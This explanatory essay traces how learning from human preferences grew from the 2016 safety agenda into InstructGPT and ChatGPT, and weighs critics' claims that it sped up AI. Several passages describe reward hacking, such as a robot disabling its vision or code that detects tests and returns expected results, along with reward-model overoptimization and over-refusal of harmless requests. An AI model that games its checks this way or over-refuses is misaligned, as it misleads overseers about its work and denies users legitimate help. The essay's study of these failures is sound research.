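# Did Practical AI Safety Research Speed Up AI? The Case of Learning from Human Preferences

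## Safety research as ordinary machine learning engineering

AI safety research tries to keep artificial intelligence systems from doing harm that their makers did not intend. In the early 2010s its best-known writers, among them the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, came from outside machine learning and wrote about machines far more intelligent than people. In 2016 a group of machine learning researchers instead described safety as a set of practical faults in existing systems, which could be studied by experiment like any other engineering problem. Members of the group took up training systems on human judgments of their behavior, a technique that later became a standard step in making chat products such as ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Critics argue that the technique sped up the technology its developers meant to make safe. Defenders answer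 that it did so only slightly, and that safety research needed it.

Both sides use "alignment" to mean getting an AI system to do what its designers or users intend. OpenAI's *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016), a short announcement by Paul Christiano and Greg Brockman, describes the goal plainly as systems that "do what people actually want them to do". Capabilities are what a system can do, whether or not anybody uses it well. The two are harder to separate in a product than on paper, since a household robot that understands what its owner wants is better aligned and, as far as the owner can tell, also a better robot. A base model is a language model that has learned only to predict text. Given a question, it may continue with more questions, because lists of questions are common in its training text. Making it answer reliably takes further training, and the two sides disagree about how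 much of that training counts as alignment and how much as capabilities.

The counterfactual effect of a piece of work is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. In *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*, an interview with Robert Wiblin, the machine learning researcher Chris Olah said that someone who joins a crowded research area may bring about its results "a week earlier or a month earlier". Olah was talking about benefits, but the same reasoning applies to harms. If other people would have produced a technique a month later, its developers moved AI forward by about a month, however many customers the resulting products have.

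### The 2016 agenda

The approach took its agenda from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). Dario Amodei, Olah and Dan Mané of Google Brain, a Google research group, wrote it with Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford, Christiano of Berkeley, and John Schulman of OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory about half a year old.

Amodei and colleagues wrote about accidents, which they defined as "unintended and harmful behavior" that can arise when people design a real-world AI system badly. This definition excludes deliberate misuse, privacy, fairness and the economic effects of AI, which they list as neighboring topics.

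"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" sorts accidents by the point in the design process at which the fault enters, and illustrates each kind with the same fictional office-cleaning robot. Sometimes the designer writes down the wrong objective function, the formula that scores a learning system's behavior and so defines its goal. This can cause negative side effects. If the robot earns reward only for moving a box across the room, it has no reason to steer around a vase in its path. A penalty for breaking the vase helps only a little, because an office holds too many breakable things to list. Reward hacking happens when the objective contains a loophole. For example, if the robot is rewarded for an office in which it sees no mess, it may disable its own vision.

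In other cases the designer could recognize the right result but cannot practically check for it often. For example, the robot should throw away a candy wrapper but set aside a stray cellphone. It could ask the staff about every object, but that would take far too much of their time. Amodei and colleagues called this problem scalable oversight.

Even with a sound objective, learning can go wrong. One problem is safe exploration. A robot trying out mopping strategies, for example, should not try a wet mop on an electrical outlet. Another is robustness to distributional shift, which is any difference between the situations a system trained on and those it meets in use. A robot that learned to clean offices may do damage on a factory floor with habits that worked well in offices.

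Each problem came with proposals for small experiments. For side effects, a simulated agent would push a block through a room full of vases, placed differently on every run, to test whether it could learn to avoid them without being told to. For distributional shift, the proposal was to build a speech recognizer that could detect when its output was uncertain. Amodei had built speech systems, and in *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (Wiblin, 2017) he described how a recognizer trained on 10,000 hours of American speech did terribly on British or Indian accents.

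The engineering framing presents AI safety as a set of practical problems in current machine learning systems that researchers can test now. Amodei and colleagues adopted it openly. Public discussion had focused on extreme scenarios involving superintelligent machines, which they thought were unnecessary for a productive discussion and liable to lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision". They distinguished their work from that of a "futurist community", in which they included the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California. They wrote that these groups had worked at a more philosophical level and had so far paid little attention to modern machine learning.

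The researchers still took long-term danger seriously. They bet that the same faults would appear in weak and strong systems, so that practice on the weak ones would help with the strong ones. Amodei gave Wiblin the example of a Google photo application that had labeled a Black user as a gorilla, and whose training pictures of people were mostly of white people. An artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system with roughly human breadth of ability) that learned in a simulation and then entered the real world might break a great deal for a related reason. He also conceded that powerful systems would almost certainly have problems of their own, and said he was much less confident that anyone could identify those in advance. The agenda therefore covered the part of the danger that researchers could already see in weak systems, and the 2016 paper could not show how large that part was.

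In the paper's introduction, Amodei and colleagues also predicted that the better the field became at anticipating these problems, the more successful it would be "in developing increasingly useful, relevant, and important AI systems". People who now warn that this kind of safety research makes AI more useful, and therefore more widely built, are repeating a point that its founders offered at the start as a reason to do the work.

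### Winning over the mainstream

The engineering framing was also used to persuade mainstream researchers and laboratories to take up safety work. This use can be called the legitimacy strategy, and there is good evidence that it was deliberate. Amodei told Wiblin that the machine learning community largely took AI safety to be about machines that malevolently rise up against their creators. Even colleagues who knew better worried that talking about safety would feed that fear. He also found the existing safety community's discussions of utility functions and incentives too abstract to act on. His solution was to leave AGI out of the research, since nobody can run experiments on a system that does not exist, and to find a present-day problem similar enough to the future one to teach researchers something about it.

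The announcements that accompanied the paper had the same emphasis. Olah (2016), in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, called most earlier discussion "very hypothetical and speculative" and asked for practical approaches to engineering. OpenAI acknowledged that many machine learning researchers wondered how much safety research anybody could do yet.

Funders had noticed the same gap. GiveWell, the charity evaluator from which the grant-maker Open Philanthropy grew, had begun its review *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* by asking why mainstream computer scientists engaged so little with the arguments about AI risk. When the 2016 paper appeared, Karnofsky (2016) highly recommended it to anyone who wanted a sense of how tractable the risks were, in an Open Philanthropy blog post also titled *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. He disclosed that four of the paper's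 six authors were friends and technical advisors of the organization. His praise is therefore better evidence of what this funder hoped to support than of how outsiders judged the work.

Outsiders seem to have liked the paper too, though the main account of their reaction is Amodei's own. Two months after publication, in Conn (2016), *Concrete Problems in AI Safety with Dario Amodei and Seth Baum*, he reported friendly press coverage, with headlines about Google getting practical. He also cited Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist and outspoken skeptic about long-term AI risk, who had told a reporter that these were the right people asking the right questions. Amodei thought that vagueness, the lack of anything to work on, had put off people like Etzioni. He called his disagreement with the long-term safety community "tactical" because he shared some of its concerns but wanted problems he could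 test.

Amodei joined OpenAI in the summer of 2016. A year later, the laboratory had about 55 staff, and its safety team consisted of Amodei and Christiano, with a third member about to start. Amodei told Wiblin that some colleagues now saw how safety work could be done, while others replied that he was showing them machine learning work and that they did not see its connection to AGI. He allowed that they might be right, and said he would be "pretty happy in that world" because he would simply have pursued a different direction in machine learning. Whether that outcome would be harmless depends on how the extra machine learning work affects the pace of AI, which his answer does not address.

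### Where human feedback fits

Learning from human feedback falls mainly under scalable oversight. In the cleaning example, the real objective is something like how happy the user would be after inspecting the office for a few hours. A learning system makes thousands of attempts, and no one can spend hours inspecting the result of each one. Designers therefore rely on signals that are easy to check, such as visible dirt, but a robot that scores well on visible dirt may be sweeping it under the rug.

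Amodei and colleagues suggested a setting for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from a reward. In their setting, the system sees its true reward on only a small fraction of occasions. One way to make the most of those occasions is to train a second model that predicts the reward the rest of the time. They proposed starting with simple control tasks in which the reward is visible in a random 10% of runs, then moving to Atari video games, and then to tasks with a much more complex reward that a person might supply directly. They wrote that a good method would probably be "useful for reinforcement learning, independent of its relevance to safety".

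The problem was also commercial. Amodei told Conn that nobody would buy a robot that asked its owner a question every two minutes, and that having to ask every time might "destroy the economic value of the system". Here the safety engineer and the product manager both want a machine that learns what people want without asking them too often.

The following year, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) reported experiments close to the upper rungs of that ladder. People compared pairs of short video clips of a system's behavior, and a second model learned to predict their choices and supplied the reward. On Atari games and simulated robots, people had to give feedback on less than 1% of what the system did. Christiano and colleagues cite a long earlier literature on learning from human ratings. Their claimed contribution was making it work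 with modern deep learning, using little enough human feedback to be practical. They cited the 2016 agenda as one source of the concern behind their work, and in the same opening passage wrote that overcoming the difficulty "could increase the reach of machine learning more broadly".

Amodei described the work to Wiblin as both a machine learning result and a safety result. The method solved tasks that machine learning had been unable to solve because nobody could write down the reward for them, and it helped safety by making goals easier to specify. He placed it under reward hacking as well as oversight, and called it a little progress on one problem among many. He was right to be modest, because a learned reward can remove one loophole and introduce another. The 2016 paper had already warned that a learned reward function may have pathologically high values somewhere, which a system could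 find and exploit.

The 2016 agenda had six authors, and three of them later worked on learning from human preferences or on the products that used it. Christiano was first author of the preference paper and Amodei was last author. Both were at OpenAI by then. Schulman, whose earlier algorithm was used to train the paper's simulated robots, later worked on OpenAI's chat products.

### Useful by design

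Amodei saw the overlap between safety and usefulness as a merit and, in a sense, a test. According to *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017), a blogger's notes on a talk with him, he held that safety work should be worth doing as machine learning even for someone with no interest in the long term, because practical results provide a check on research. His main example was that researchers had made great progress in getting machines to predict and act, but much less in giving them complex goals. He thought the gap mostly limited where people could apply the technology at the time, but would become dangerous if it grew too large.

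The blogger then asked why anyone should do this work for altruistic reasons if industry also wants systems that do as they are told. Amodei replied that safety research has short-run benefits but larger long-run ones, so companies will tend to underinvest in it. He added that the field had more promising directions than researchers, so which ones were explored depended heavily on what individual researchers cared about. If the work really would have been neglected, the people who did it made a large difference both to safety and to whatever commercial progress it brought. Both effects were smaller if companies would soon have done the work anyway.

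He told Wiblin that he was not trying to slow AI down and that, "if anything", his work might accelerate progress a little, "although that's probably a minor effect". He gave no estimate, and there was little to base one on in July 2017, when the method was still confined to video games and simulated robots. The idea that safety research should also be useful to AI developers has persisted. Gleave (2025), in *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks*, argued that now that leading developers are spread over several countries, safety researchers must produce techniques so effective that they become competitive advantages.

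The dispute over preference training involves three questions: whether the work was commercially valuable, whether and by how much it brought powerful AI closer, and, if it did, whether what safety research learned was worth the lost time. An answer to one does not settle the next. For example, a technique can earn a great deal of money but do little to speed up AI if rivals were about to find it or had a substitute.

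## How learning from human preferences works and how it reached chat products

Researchers now call the technique reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The neural network that predicts people's choices is called the reward model, and the system that learns from its scores is called the policy. Once the policy improves, developers can ask people to compare its new outputs and repeat the process.

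The reward model saves human labor. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI's first experiments with the method on text. The policy made two million attempts in a training run, and the reward model scored all of them, while people supplied at most 60,000 judgments.

### Turning comparisons into scores

Comparisons avoid two problems with ratings. When Ziegler and colleagues asked labelers, the workers who judge outputs, to rate outputs from 1 to 10, two good labelers often used the scale differently. The ratings also drifted during training as labelers got used to the changing outputs.

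A comparison contains no scores, so the reward model has to infer them. It does this with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If outputs A and B have scores r_A and r_B, the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

Suppose A scores 2.0 and B scores 1.0. Then exp(2.0) is 7.39 and exp(1.0) is 2.72, and the predicted probability is 7.39 / 10.11, or 73%. Elo ratings in chess work in much the same way, since the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one will beat the other. Only the difference matters, so scores of 102 and 101 would also give 73%. Developers therefore fix the zero point separately, for example by setting the average score of human-written answers to 0.

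Training adjusts the reward model to reduce its loss, a number that measures how badly it predicted the person's choice:

loss = −log P(the output that the person chose)

With the natural logarithm, the loss in the example is 0.31 if the person chooses A, as predicted, and 1.31 if the person chooses B. A surprising choice also changes the scores more. Choosing A widens the gap between the two scores by an amount proportional to 0.27, and choosing B narrows it by an amount proportional to 0.73. If 100 people compared this pair and 73 of them chose A, the changes would cancel out and the gap would stay at one point. The gap therefore reflects how often people prefer A to B, not how strongly they prefer it.

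People also make mistakes, so in the 2017 experiments on games and robots, Christiano and colleagues assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time. This lowers the 73% in the example to 71%. The assumption matters more when one output is clearly better. If two outputs are ten points apart and somebody clicks the wrong one, the plain formula gives a loss of 10, and that single mistake can distort the scores. With the assumption, the loss is about 3.

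### Keeping the policy close to its starting point

A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or parts of words. The reward model scores the finished answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm then makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's language projects used proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that Schulman and several coworkers published in 2017.

The reward model's scores are unreliable for text unlike the outputs it learned from, so a policy can earn high scores with bad text, as the 2016 agenda had warned. For example, Ziegler and colleagues trained a model to continue passages from books in a cheerful tone, with an automatic sentiment score as its only reward. It produced strings such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!"

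Their remedy was to subtract a penalty for drifting away from the model that training started from:

R = r(x,y) − β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

Here x is the prompt and y is the answer. The reward model's score is r(x,y), and R is the reward the policy receives. The policy gives this answer to this prompt with probability π(y|x), and the starting model would have given it with probability π_ref(y|x). The number β sets the strength of the penalty.

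Suppose a sensible answer scores 2.0, and the policy is as likely to give it as the starting model was. The ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the answer keeps its 2.0. Suppose also that some gibberish scores 3.0 because of a flaw in the reward model. The starting model would write it once in a billion attempts, and the policy now writes it half the time. The logarithm of 0.5 / 0.000000001 is about 20. If β is 0.1, the penalty is 2.0 and the gibberish ends up with 1.0, so training pushes the policy back toward the sensible answer. If β is 0.03, the penalty is only 0.6 and the gibberish ends up with 2.4, more than the sensible answer. Ziegler and colleagues used both values, 0.1 for summarizing news articles and 0.03 for summarizing Reddit posts.

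They also gave a formula for the policy that perfect training would produce. It multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by exp(r/β), then rescales the results so that they add up to one. If β is 1, scoring one point more than another answer raises an answer's probability relative to the other by a factor of about 2.7. If β is 0.1, the factor is about 22,000. Choosing β therefore means deciding how much to trust the reward model's scores.

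The penalty also encourages the policy to keep some variety in its answers. But it offers little protection when the reward model overrates something the starting model already wrote often. A fluent, plausible falsehood, for example, may incur almost no penalty because the starting model was already likely to write it.

### Games, robots and a backflip

Christiano and colleagues first tested the method on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games, all of which already had a score. They hid the score from the system and used it afterward to measure how well the system had learned. Contractors received one or two sentences of instructions per task, then compared pairs of clips lasting one or two seconds each. They typically spent three to five seconds on a pair, and each task required between 30 minutes and five hours of human time.

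On the robot tasks, 700 comparisons were enough to nearly match ordinary reinforcement learning with the real score. On a robot called Ant, human judgments worked clearly better than simulated judgments based on the real score. The contractors had been told to favor clips in which the robot stood upright, and this helped it learn to move.

The Atari games were harder, and the results with 5,500 human comparisons per game were mixed. In the racing game Enduro, a system that explores at random rarely passes another car. People rewarded any progress toward passing one, and the system that learned from them outperformed a standard algorithm trained on the game's real score. In Qbert, the system never got past the first level with human feedback, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. Each result with human feedback came from a single training run, and for two of the robots one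 of the researchers gave the feedback because time was short. The experiments are good evidence that the method could work, but they show only roughly how reliable it was.

The researchers also taught behaviors for which no score existed. Using 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time, they trained a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips and land upright. With 800 comparisons, another robot learned to move forward on one leg. In Enduro, they used about 1,300 comparisons to train a car to keep level with the traffic. The researchers gave this feedback themselves and judged the results by watching videos.

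The timing of feedback also mattered. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start, the reward model learned only part of the goal. In Pong, a tennis-like game, the system sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to very long rallies. The policy had moved into situations that the early comparisons did not cover. Human error could not have been the cause, because these runs used simulated judgments.

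By then human time was no longer the main obstacle. Training on one Atari game cost about $25 in computing, and the roughly five hours of labeling would have cost about $36 at the US minimum wage.

### The move to language

Christiano had written about the general approach since 2015 and joined OpenAI full-time in 2017. He considered running the first project with simulated feedback alone, but Amodei, then his manager, convinced him that real human feedback would be more compelling. He hoped to complete the next step, a version for language models, in the first half of 2018. He wanted to build on it with more ambitious methods, in which AI systems would help people judge work too difficult for them to judge alone.

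In mid-2017 Alec Radford, an OpenAI researcher who later led the work on the first GPT models, helped Christiano build a prototype. It used an LSTM, an older type of network that processes text one piece at a time. Transformers, which nearly all later language models use, were not yet available. The prototype did not look promising enough to scale up. Two years later the method worked on a transformer, which suggests that the 2017 attempt mainly lacked a good enough language model. A larger team and better software may also have helped.

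Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI around the time of the prototype and was more convinced than Christiano that language was the right domain for studying the problem. In 2018 Irving started a larger team, which had to build much of its own infrastructure because other OpenAI researchers were developing the language model GPT-2 at the same time. The team finished its first project in 2019. Christiano later estimated that his original schedule had been too optimistic by a factor of about 2.5.

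For that project, Ziegler and colleagues used a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. Labelers saw four possible outputs and picked the best. Two of the tasks were to continue a passage in a particular style, cheerful in one and vividly descriptive in the other. After the model had trained on 5,000 judgments per task, labelers preferred its continuations to those from before preference training 88% of the time for cheerfulness and 86% for description. Using 20,000 judgments made no clear difference.

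Summaries went less well. After 60,000 judgments, the models had become what the researchers called "smart copiers". They copied whole sentences 71% of the time when summarizing Reddit posts and 98% of the time with news articles, though they did learn to skip irrelevant openings. Labelers still preferred these summaries to ones written by people, by 96% to 4% for Reddit and 84% to 16% for news. But they slightly preferred simply copying the first three sentences to using the models' summaries.

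One advantage of copying is that a sentence taken from an article is usually true to it. The researchers found that 26 of 30 Reddit summaries and 29 of 30 news summaries were accurate, compared with 8 and 19 for a model that had only learned to imitate human-written summaries. The labelers were told to penalize inaccuracy but not copying, and copied text is quick to check, so some may have used copying as a shortcut for judging accuracy. The policy learned what the labelers rewarded, and the drift penalty could not correct that.

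The task was also ambiguous. When shown four outputs, the researchers themselves agreed on the best one only about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. They collected judgments continuously while the model trained, which made it hard to notice poor labeling before it affected the result.

Another failure came from a programming error that reversed the sign of the reward. This alone would usually have produced gibberish, but the same error also reversed the sign of the drift penalty, so the text stayed fluent. The model learned to write only sexually explicit text, however innocent the opening, because the labelers had been told to give such text very low marks. The researchers were asleep during training and discovered the problem only after it had finished.

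### From summaries to a usable method

Irving later left for DeepMind, and Christiano took over the team. Its next paper, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), kept the summarization task and focused on the quality of the judgments. Labelers received detailed instructions and regular feedback, and could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room. The researchers also collected judgments in large batches between training runs, which left time to check them. Labelers ended up agreeing with the researchers on 77% of pairs of summaries, compared with 73% agreement among the researchers themselves.

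The task was to summarize a Reddit post in fewer than 48 tokens. The starting model had already been through supervised fine-tuning, which is further training to imitate example answers, in this case summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts. The reward model then learned from 64,832 comparisons.

Labelers compared each model's summaries with those written by Reddit users. They preferred the summaries of a preference-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters 61% of the time, compared with 43% for an imitation-only model ten times as large. A preference-trained model with 6.7 billion parameters did better than both. The preference-trained models had some advantage because they wrote longer summaries, but the 6.7-billion-parameter model still won about 65% of comparisons after the researchers corrected for length. It also wrote good summaries of news articles, although its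 preference training had used only Reddit posts.

Stiennon and colleagues could not afford to collect an equally large set of carefully written summaries for the imitation model to learn from, so their experiment does not separate the benefit of learning from comparisons from the benefit of better data. It therefore does not settle whether imitation would have worked nearly as well, as some defenders say.

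The researchers also tested what happens when training optimizes a policy too strongly for the reward model's score. Using an earlier version of the reward model, they trained a series of policies with weaker and weaker drift penalties and asked labelers to judge the summaries. A little optimization improved the summaries. With more, labelers liked them less while the predicted scores stayed high, and eventually the summaries with the highest predicted scores tended to be the ones labelers liked least.

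Reinforcement learning for the 6.7-billion-parameter model took about 320 GPU-days, or 320 days of work for one specialized chip, and labelers spent thousands of hours on the comparisons. Even so, Christiano thought this project had brought the method to the point where it seemed ready for use in products. Some members of the team began applying it to OpenAI's commercial models. Ryan Lowe came to lead that effort, which became a separate team. Christiano left at the start of 2021 to return to theoretical work. Jan Leike, who had co-written the 2017 paper while at DeepMind, took over Christiano's team.

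### InstructGPT and ChatGPT

The commercial work led to InstructGPT, a family of models based on GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues built the models and described them in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). The earlier projects had trained a model for one task at a time, but InstructGPT had to handle whatever customers asked for. OpenAI used a screening test to choose about 40 contractors, who supplied the examples and judgments.

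The training had three stages:

| Stage | What people supplied | Prompts | What the stage produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Example answers | About 13,000 | A model that imitates the examples |
| Reward modeling | Rankings of four to nine answers per prompt | About 33,000 | A reward model |
| Reinforcement learning | No new judgments | About 31,000 | InstructGPT |

Rankings yield many comparisons for little extra work, since a labeler who ranks nine answers has in effect compared 36 pairs. These pairs overlap heavily, and when Ouyang and colleagues mixed them as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted, learning the particular examples too closely and predicting new ones less well. They solved this by processing all the pairs from a prompt together.

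The largest InstructGPT model had 175 billion parameters, but its reward model had 6 billion. A larger reward model needed far more computing and was sometimes unstable in training. In the last stage, the drift penalty applied at every token and measured how far the model had moved from the one produced in the first stage.

Reinforcement learning also made the models worse at some standard language tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues called this an "alignment tax". They greatly reduced it by mixing some of GPT-3's original training, which was predicting ordinary text, into the last stage. Labelers liked the resulting models' answers about as much as before, and strongly preferred them to GPT-3's.

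Most of the prompts came from people trying out OpenAI's models through its API, the service customers use to send text to a model. Customers seldom gave GPT-3 plain instructions, so OpenAI first had contractors write instructions and answers. It trained an early InstructGPT only to imitate these examples, then collected the prompts that people sent to it. This supervised fine-tuning was thus already good enough for public use before any reinforcement learning. Writing tasks such as stories made up about 46% of the prompts to the later model, and chat about 8%.

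Ouyang and colleagues told labelers to put helpfulness to the user first during training, even when a request might be harmful, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The researchers explained that training the models to decline harmful requests would have required difficult design decisions, which they left to later work. At this stage, preference training therefore mostly taught the models to be useful to customers.

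In January 2022, OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) announced that InstructGPT models had become the default on its API. Customers had been able to use test versions for more than a year. This was the first time OpenAI had applied its alignment research to a product.

In *WebGPT*, another OpenAI team (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) trained GPT-3 to answer questions using a text-only web browser. The model wrote commands to search, follow links and quote passages. It learned from about 6,000 demonstrations by people using the browser and about 21,500 comparisons of answers. It had to cite sources so that labelers could check an answer without researching the question themselves, which was a practical attempt at scalable oversight.

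The best version of WebGPT wrote 64 answers to each question and returned the one that the reward model scored highest, without using reinforcement learning. Labelers preferred its answers to those of the imitation-only model 68% of the time, compared with 58% for the version that used reinforcement learning. Nakano and colleagues suggested that visiting many websites and choosing among the results afterward helps. Most of the benefit of human comparisons was thus available without the most complicated part of RLHF, though producing 64 answers takes far more computing per question. People preferred the best version's answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time, and to the top-voted answers on Reddit 69% of the time.

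OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, as a free research preview. It called ChatGPT a sibling of InstructGPT and said it had used the same methods for both, with slight differences in data collection. The main addition was conversation. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now*, people wrote sample dialogues in which they played both the user and the assistant. The underlying model was also newer, from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 series. The launch came about five and a half years after the paper on Atari games and robots, and about two years after Christiano judged the method ready for products.

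### Preference training beside automatic checks

In 2025 and 2026, developers of leading models have used preference training alongside reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can check, such as solving math problems with known answers or writing software that must pass a set of tests. The policy still learns by trial and error, but a checking program replaces the reward model. If the correct answer is 42, a solution that ends in 42 gets a reward of 1 and any other gets 0. No labeler has to compare the solutions, so developers can run this training on a very large scale.

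Automatic checks can still have loopholes. A model may write code that detects the tests and returns the expected results without solving the problem, which is a form of the reward hacking that the 2016 agenda described. Automatic checks are also of little use for judging whether an explanation is clear, advice is tactful, or a refusal is reasonable. Developers still use preference training for these qualities, often with other AI models making some of the comparisons. Recent progress in mathematics and programming probably owes less to human comparisons than the chat products of 2022 did, although both kinds of training use similar reinforcement learning methods.

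## The case that tractable safety work is the most commercially useful and sped up AI

OpenAI's chat products grew out of a technique that researchers had developed for the sake of safety. Some critics see a general pattern in this. They argue that researchers who pick safety problems because they can make progress on them now will tend to pick the problems that keep AI companies from selling their systems. The argument has five premises:

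1. Researchers can study a safety problem by experiment today only if today's systems show it.
2. Faults that today's systems show are faults that customers run into.
3. Fixing such a fault removes an obstacle to selling the system.
4. Sales attract investment and competitors.
5. Investment and competition bring dangerous capabilities closer.

Premise 1 is nearly true by definition, since the engineering framing meant choosing problems that researchers could test on current systems. The few exceptions include pure mathematics and studies of small models that researchers train to misbehave on purpose. Premise 2 holds almost as firmly for a product with millions of users, but only for faults that bother the user. For example, an invented court case embarrasses the lawyer who relied on the chatbot, but a convincing fraudulent email harms someone other than the customer who asked for it.

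The other three premises are empirical, and each could be false. A safety fix can reduce sales, for example by making a model so cautious that it refuses harmless requests. Investors may put money into AI for reasons unrelated to the fix. The list also omits the condition that a fix brings dangerous capabilities closer only if the fault would otherwise have lasted longer.

Critics who use the argument say that the work sped up AI, that the researchers could have foreseen this, and that they chose their justifications to suit what they already wanted to do. Each charge needs its own evidence, because a researcher might speed up AI in a way nobody could have predicted, or might foresee the effect and honestly judge that the work was still worth doing.

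### Safety that the market supplies

Michael Nielsen, a physicist and writer at the Astera Institute, has made this argument since 2023. He knew some of the people involved. In *Which Future?* (2026), he recalls that he attended OpenAI's founding meeting in 2015 but declined any further involvement. He says Olah and Brockman credit his book on neural networks with helping bring them into the field.

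Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, called practical alignment work "extremely accelerationist". His example was Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Tay quickly learned from users to repeat racial slurs and deny the Holocaust. If ChatGPT had behaved like Tay, he wrote, AI would still be getting minor mentions on the inside pages of newspapers. He also compared alignment techniques to the systems that control when a nuclear bomb goes off. Without those systems there would be no nuclear threat, because nobody would build bombs that exploded at random.

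The comparison with Tay probably overstates what preference training did, because Tay, unlike ChatGPT, learned from the public while in use. The realistic alternative to ChatGPT was a similar model trained only on example dialogues, and OpenAI's customers had already used an early InstructGPT of that kind. But this objection weakens Nielsen's broader point less, since training a model on good example answers is also practical alignment work.

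In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) called commercially useful safety work "market-supplied safety". Companies have their own reasons to make sure that a toaster does not electrocute its owner. Airlines lose a lot of money when planes crash, and deaths per passenger have fallen by a factor of roughly 50 in 50 years. Markets are worse at preventing harm that comes late, as with asbestos, or falls on outsiders, as with air pollution. Nielsen expects many of the harms from advanced AI to be of these kinds.

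Nielsen's version of premise 5 is unusual because he thinks control of superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, is a secondary concern. Most people who worry about superintelligence fear losing control of it, but he thinks a deep enough understanding of biology or physics is dangerous whoever has it. A company can train its model to refuse to design a virus, but other people can undo that training. He cites a group led by the biologist Kevin Esvelt, which found that a few hundred dollars of further training made an openly available language model far more helpful for producing pandemic agents.

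Nielsen compares making an AI system safe with making matches safe. Societies control fire mainly through building materials, fire codes and alarms rather than through safer matches, and the United States spent about $273 billion on such protection in 2014. In his view, alignment work brings AI systems to market sooner but does not make the society around them any safer. How bad that is depends on whether science will discover weapons that are cheap, easy to make and catastrophic. Nielsen thinks this is very likely, but he accepts that people he respects have the opposite intuition and that neither side can prove its case.

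In 2023 he described practical alignment work as a dilemma, because it might be the only route to safe systems but might also hasten disaster. By 2025 he thought it almost never made sense for one more person to do safety work that companies would pay for anyway, and he recommended work on governance or on slowing development instead. He also wrote that many alignment researchers at OpenAI and at Anthropic, the rival company that Amodei and other former OpenAI staff founded, had made extinction or something similarly bad more likely, though he desperately hoped he was wrong.

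Steve Byrnes, a safety researcher and a colleague of Nielsen's at Astera, objected that if a single superintelligent system dominates the world, everything depends on whether that system is aligned. Nielsen answered that alignment would still be only part of the goal, and that there will always be people to work on it. He thinks alignment work so far has made such a system arrive sooner, if it arrives, but has also made it less likely to be the only one.

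Nielsen's position contains a tension, because if companies will supply this kind of safety anyway, one more alignment researcher does little to speed up AI or make it safer. Nielsen says that Tay's failure helped give OpenAI and Anthropic an incentive to develop techniques such as RLHF. That failure may have encouraged companies to use RLHF, but it cannot explain where RLHF came from, because Christiano was writing about the general approach in 2015, the year before Tay.

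In a comment on *What just happened?* (2026), an essay by former DeepMind and OpenAI researcher Richard Ngo, a reader who writes as Raemon argues that the timing of safety work matters. Companies will fix an obvious problem once it starts to hurt them. Fixing it earlier brings the products forward but gives nobody more time to study the dangers that are harder to see. Safety researchers could therefore speed up AI by a year without making it safer, even if the market would have done the same work a year later.

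Another reader replied that a problem can be obvious enough for a company to work on it without being obvious enough for the world to stop and wait until somebody has solved it. In that case, nobody can count on having enough time later, so starting early is valuable. Raemon's argument also assumes that researchers learn little from early work that they would not learn just as well later.

### Removing a bottleneck

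Nielsen's argument concerns practical alignment work in general. In January 2023, Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion forum LessWrong, responded to Christiano's defense of his work on RLHF with a more specific claim, that work on RLHF had directly addressed a bottleneck to commercialization. Habryka said he had been making this argument for two years.

Relieving a bottleneck can have an effect out of proportion to the effort. Suppose a language model has learned enough to help a customer draft a contract, but responds to the request with a list of similar requests. Making the model larger may do little for sales, while training it to answer could turn it into a product. If language models were in this position around 2021, a small team training them to answer requests could have brought in more money than a much larger team expanding their knowledge.

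This supports premise 3, but only if the bottleneck was hard to remove by other means. Ngo finds Habryka's reasons persuasive, but Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team, replied to Ngo that he thinks AI companies compete mainly on how intelligent their models are. He considers alignment "much more a 'secondary' axis" and thinks very smart models are valuable even when they are not especially well aligned. Marks was describing the market of 2026, so he may be right about today's models and Habryka may have been right about those of 2021, which had more unused ability.

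### How alignment research lost its boundary

Ngo worked on safety at DeepMind from 2018 to 2020 and joined OpenAI in 2021. He writes about "pragmatic alignment", by which he means a community of people who justified their work by its expected effect on the world. He says they almost never objected when others misused that kind of justification. He thinks they ended up accepting nearly any such argument for building AI systems or working with AI companies.

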